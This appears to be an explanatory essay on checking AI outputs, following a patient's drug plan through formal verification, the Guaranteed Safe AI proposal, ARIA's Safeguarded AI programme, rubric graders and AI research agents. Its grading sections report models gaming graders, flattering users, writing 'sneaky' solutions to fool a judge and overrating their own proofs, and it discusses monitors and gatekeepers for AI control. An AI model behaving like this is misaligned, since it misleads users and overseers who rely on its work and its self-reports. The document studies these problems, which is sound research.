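Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly. Rosa weighs 58 kg and her creatinine is 1.0, so she meets two conditions and the lower dose is right. A solver can confirm this, or someone can prove it in Lean. But if the clinic's scale reads 3 kg too low, Rosa actually weighs 61 kg, and the same rule gives 5 mg instead.

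A program can check the claim about interactions by looking up each of Rosa's medicines in a database. A recorded interaction would refute the claim. If the program finds none, the claim is still unproven, because the database may be incomplete or Rosa may take a herbal remedy that isn't on her list.

The stroke claim is a causal prediction that compares a year with the drug to a year without it, and Rosa will live through only one of them. Clinical trials provide averages for groups of patients, and a statistician can check the calculations. Someone must still judge whether Rosa is similar enough to those patients, and nothing that happens to her this year will show whether 5% and 2% were the right figures.

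The last claim depends on what Rosa cares about. Suppose the drug raises her risk of major bleeding by 1.5 percentage points. If she considers a major bleed as bad as a stroke, the 3-point reduction in stroke risk outweighs the extra bleeding. If she considers a bleed three times as bad, the extra bleeding counts as 4.5 points, and she should refuse the drug. A program can do this arithmetic, but Rosa has to decide how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke.

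| Part of the plan | What can check it | What the check relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | solver or proof checker | the rule and Rosa's measurements |
| Interactions | database lookup | a complete database and list of medicines |
| Effect on stroke risk | statistics from trials | Rosa's similarity to the trial patients |
| Worth the bleeding risk | arithmetic | Rosa's own weights |

An error score from a graph of the model's reasoning could draw the doctor's attention to any of the four sentences, but it wouldn't prove any of them right or wrong. Checking every sentence wouldn't reveal what the plan leaves out, such as a safer treatment.

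### A proof that covers the consequences

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is the most ambitious proposal for extending proof to tasks like this one. In it, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a family of systems in which an AI's output takes effect only after a program has checked its likely consequences. The check needs three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the output would affect the world
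- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof or a reliable bound showing how far the output meets the specification in the model

For Rosa, the world model might give the chance of a stroke or a major bleed under each possible treatment. The specification might require the chance of a major bleed over the next year to be below 3%. The verifier would then have to prove that the plan meets this limit according to the model. The AI that wrote the plan can remain a black box, because the proof is about the plan.

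Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. They also point out that if other drivers start to behave differently around self-driving cars, a million safe miles may be weak evidence that the next million will be safe.

The paper ranks possible versions of each component. World models range from none, through causal models fully audited by human experts, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers range from informal tests to a proof short enough for people to read. The paper considers only the top three of the eleven verifier levels to provide a strong guarantee. With the lowest of those three, users can find out how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked.

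One of the paper's examples is a medical agent whose specification asks for precise diagnoses and "precise and effective treatment recommendations", and whose world model covers the human body and its environment. A verifier can't use either until someone builds what these phrases describe. The 3% limit on bleeding is formal enough to use, but it's a poor specification on its own because giving Rosa no treatment would probably meet it, just as the empty list met the weak specification for sorting.

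### When the model is wrong

A proof about a world model applies to the real world only as far as the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the remaining risk. Suppose the verifier has proved that a plan is safe in the model for n steps, and the chance that the model goes wrong is at most ε at each step. Then the plan is safe in reality with a probability of at least

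```
(1 − ε)ⁿ
```

If each step is one day and ε is 0.1%, this is about 97% for a month but only 69% for a year. Lowering ε to 0.01% raises the figure for a year to about 96%. The formula is correct, but ε has to come from evidence about how well the model has worked, since no proof inside the model can provide it.

Andrew Dickson thinks such models will be too crude for the purpose. His example in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal verification tool to rule out certain faults in the onboard software, but the result did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. Eliminating every software fault would therefore reduce the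 failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson notes that a leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. A detailed model would also need measurements of its starting state. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly points out in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that biologists don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

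Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme based on these ideas, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) that a model can be imprecise and still be correct. For example, it can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. A model that includes everything that could really happen, and perhaps more, is called a *sound over-approximation*. Anything that holds for every possibility in the model also holds in reality. This answers the objection about starting measurements, because the model can include a range of values for each one.

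Such a model is hard to make precise enough to be useful. A model that puts Rosa's risk of bleeding between 0% and 40% may well be sound, but it can't show that the risk is below 3%. Human behaviour causes the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could allow a set of behaviours for each person, and the plan would have to be safe for all of them. If the model allows Rosa to skip her tablets, the verifier might still prove a limit on bleeding, but it couldn't prove that the drug protects her from strokes, because one of the allowed behaviours is never taking it. If the danger is that an AI might manipulate people, a system would need a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Nobody has yet built one, and a commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of Ammann's post asked how anyone would.

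Critics and supporters also disagree about how strong a guarantee has to be. Dickson writes that most advocates expect proofs that failure rates will be 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who has since joined the same British programme, objected that the approach doesn't rely on such proofs. He is right about the paper, which explicitly accepts a proven upper limit on the probability of harm. But this doesn't settle Dickson's main objection, because a proof that the risk is at most 1% depends on the model as much as a proof that it is zero.

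Ammann also suggests limiting how long each guarantee has to last. A monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted, and a simpler backup system takes over if they differ. The verifier then has to prove only that the backup could still return the system to safety after the next step or two. This works well for a machine that can slow down or stop. In Rosa's case, a blood test could show that her kidneys were getting worse early enough to change her treatment, but a monitor would detect a stroke too late to prevent it.

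A commenter on LessWrong called it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible, and may prove right about medicine. The commenter also approved of monitoring, but thought a real guarantee would make it pointless. This overlooks the monitor's purpose, which is to detect errors in the model that a proof about the model can't reveal.

### Narrower promises

Specifying harm is a separate problem that a perfect model of the world wouldn't solve. In Dickson's example of misinformation, a rule against false content would miss a genuine photograph that misleads people because it is presented out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system starts optimising for it.

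Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are theoretical as well as practical. Young shows that even a simplified form of the problem, in which a system checks the meaning of its own output, is NP-complete, like SAT. Solvers can often handle NP-complete problems, but someone has to supply the conditions, and nobody has a complete list of conditions for harm.

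A more modest approach is to specify only what people can define. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and a DNA synthesiser that can't produce certain pathogens. They also suggest a much harder version of the second, in which an AI verifies that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit for any given DNA sequence.

Much of the argument over DNA comes from confusing these two versions. Dickson attacks the harder one, which he says would require simulating a virus in a human body over several years. One of his readers replied that the proposal was to check narrower questions. The paper contains both versions. An engineer could plausibly prove that a synthesiser rejects every sequence on a fixed list, but the machine might still produce a new pathogen that isn't on the list. The dose rule for apixaban is useful and limited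 in the same way.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, proposes a proof-checking interface between an untrusted AI and anything important. In his replies to Dickson on LessWrong, he describes an AI that submits an action or a design with a proof that it meets a stated goal. A trusted system acts on it only if the proof passes. This extends the idea behind proof-carrying code. He also argues that people don't need a method that verifies every system, because they can design important systems to be easy to verify.

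Another commenter there pointed out a limit of this approach. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, because that is a fact about the program. Proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server would require a description of that server, including the bug. The interface can therefore protect the systems behind it much better than it can protect the rest of the world.

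Since 2024, the evidence on whether proofs can scale has moved in the proposal's favour, at least for software. Dalrymple and colleagues predicted that AI systems might take over much of the specialised work of writing proofs, and the millions of lines of proof about Signal's compiled code suggest they were right. But this progress hasn't produced a trustworthy model of a patient or a society. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for other AI safety work.

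### Safeguarded AI changes course

The largest public test of these ideas, the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, has moved in the same direction. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started the programme in mid-2024, with Dalrymple as its director. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in the physical world under mathematical safety guarantees, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on the applications part of the programme.

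In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned competition to choose a team to build specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs.

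ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the agency then dropped the second round of funding for applications in the physical world, although first-round projects could finish. One first-round team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes those people described. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser.

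The new plan, *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis* (Ammann, 2026), gives both a technical and a political reason for the change. The political reason is that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely to come in time, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. By early December 2026, it was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised a further round, with awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team and a deadline of 31 October. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

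ARIA cancelled the second round of physical applications before it started, so this change doesn't show that the original approach would have failed. But the programme will produce less evidence about the hardest part, building world models that people can trust. Ammann still lists medical devices and clinical trials as possible later applications. As AI takes over the proofs, she expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, so part of the budget pays for tools that help people examine them.

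### Scores in place of proofs

If nobody can prove that an answer is good, people usually have experts judge it or train a grader to imitate them. A *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each, can make a grader more consistent. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by 262 physicians. A language model checks which criteria each answer meets. OpenAI reported that this grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

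A small rubric for Rosa's plan might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose | 5 |
| Lists the warning signs of bleeding | 3 |
| Asks which risk worries Rosa more | 4 |

A plan with the correct dose and the warning signs scores 8 out of 12. A plan that doubles the dose but meets the other two criteria scores 7, only one point less, even though it could seriously harm Rosa. A doctor would do better to check the dose separately, reject any plan that gets it wrong, and use the rubric only on the remaining plans.

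Another problem is that a model trained to score well on a rubric learns whatever raises the score. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI studied this using a large model in place of human judges. They trained smaller graders to imitate the large model, then optimised answers against them. The scores they gave kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

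Zenan Huang and colleagues saw a version of this when they trained a language model with rubrics in 2025. The model began to open its answers by praising the user's question and to add remarks about how good its own answers were. They wrote another rubric to penalise this behaviour, but this approach only stops tricks that someone has noticed.

OpenAI had tried a different approach in 2024, called a *prover-verifier game*. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained one model to write solutions to school mathematics problems and a much smaller model to judge them. The writer earned a reward for convincing the judge with correct solutions in "helpful" rounds and with wrong ones in "sneaky" rounds. The judge then trained on both kinds of solution, and the game repeated.

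Over time the small judge became harder to fool, and people found the helpful solutions easier to check in a short time. However, people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, and the helpful writer improved only about half as much as a model trained just to get correct answers. The researchers also relied on problems with known answers to tell which solutions were wrong, and there is no known answer for Rosa's plan.

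Graders have advanced furthest on written mathematical proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, uses a grader that gives each proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor gaps and 0 if it is fundamentally wrong. DeepSeek first trained the grader on scores from human experts. But a grader can give a bad proof the right score while reporting mistakes that don't exist, so DeepSeek trained a second grader to check whether the reported mistakes were real.

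DeepSeek then trained the proof-writing model against this grader. When asked to assess its own work, an early version tended to call its proofs correct even when the grader could easily find errors, so DeepSeek also rewarded the model for honest self-assessment. As the proofs got harder to mark, DeepSeek replaced the human scores with scores from repeated runs of the two graders, which it reported matched expert judgements well. The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam Competition.

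How closely an automatic grader agrees with experts depends on what researchers measure. In the same month, Google DeepMind reported correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 between its automatic proof grader and human experts on two sets of problems. Those figures compare the overall scores of different models, so errors on single proofs can cancel out. The grader also had a reference solution and marking guidelines. In the FaithSieve tests on single olympiad proofs, GPT-5.4 on its own caught nearly all the wrong proofs but also rejected about a fifth of the correct ones. That is accurate enough to be very useful for training or a first reading, but a mathematician would still want to check an important result.

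Mathematical proofs are also unusually well suited to grading, because experts largely agree on what makes a proof correct. They agree much less about whether a treatment is worthwhile or a piece of research is interesting.

### Working experiments and rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on a task that mixes checkable work with this kind of judgement. They gave the main research question from each of two papers that were not yet public to a separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for GPUs. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a leading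 conference.

The agents did almost all of the engineering by themselves. They reviewed earlier research, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers fixed one bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

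The authors still rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6.

| Part of the work | How to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Running the experiments | run the code again | completed, with code to reproduce the results |
| Staying within nine pages | count the pages | both papers too long |
| Choosing data and methods | expert judgement | poorly justified |
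| Drawing conclusions | logic and expert judgement | not supported by the evidence |
| Contributing something new | expert judgement | too little |

The paper on tables shows how an agent can run sound experiments and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. The agent tried six ways of detecting unusual data from the model's internal numbers. None worked well, so it concluded that such signals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap", because six failures don't show that every other method would fail. Running the code again would confirm all six results without exposing the mistake. A step-by-step logic check could have caught it, but couldn't have suggested a better method.

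Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign that the agents had cheated. The agents began with ambitious claims and gave them up when the tests failed, but often too soon, on the basis of small or artificial datasets. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for the model unspent.

Feedback from AI reviewers didn't fix the projects either. Each agent could send its draft to a separate copy of the model that acted as a conference reviewer, and in fifteen rounds that reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including that six failures didn't support a general conclusion. But it listed the most serious problems among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their methods. An outside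 AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

Two papers are too few to show how often agents would fail at research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same problems, so the problems weren't limited to one model. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them on more papers.

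The study also can't show whether the AI reviewer was a good judge. The reviewer rejected every draft, and the experts rejected both final papers, but a program that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts just as well. To measure the reviewer's accuracy, researchers would need to include some papers that deserve to be accepted.
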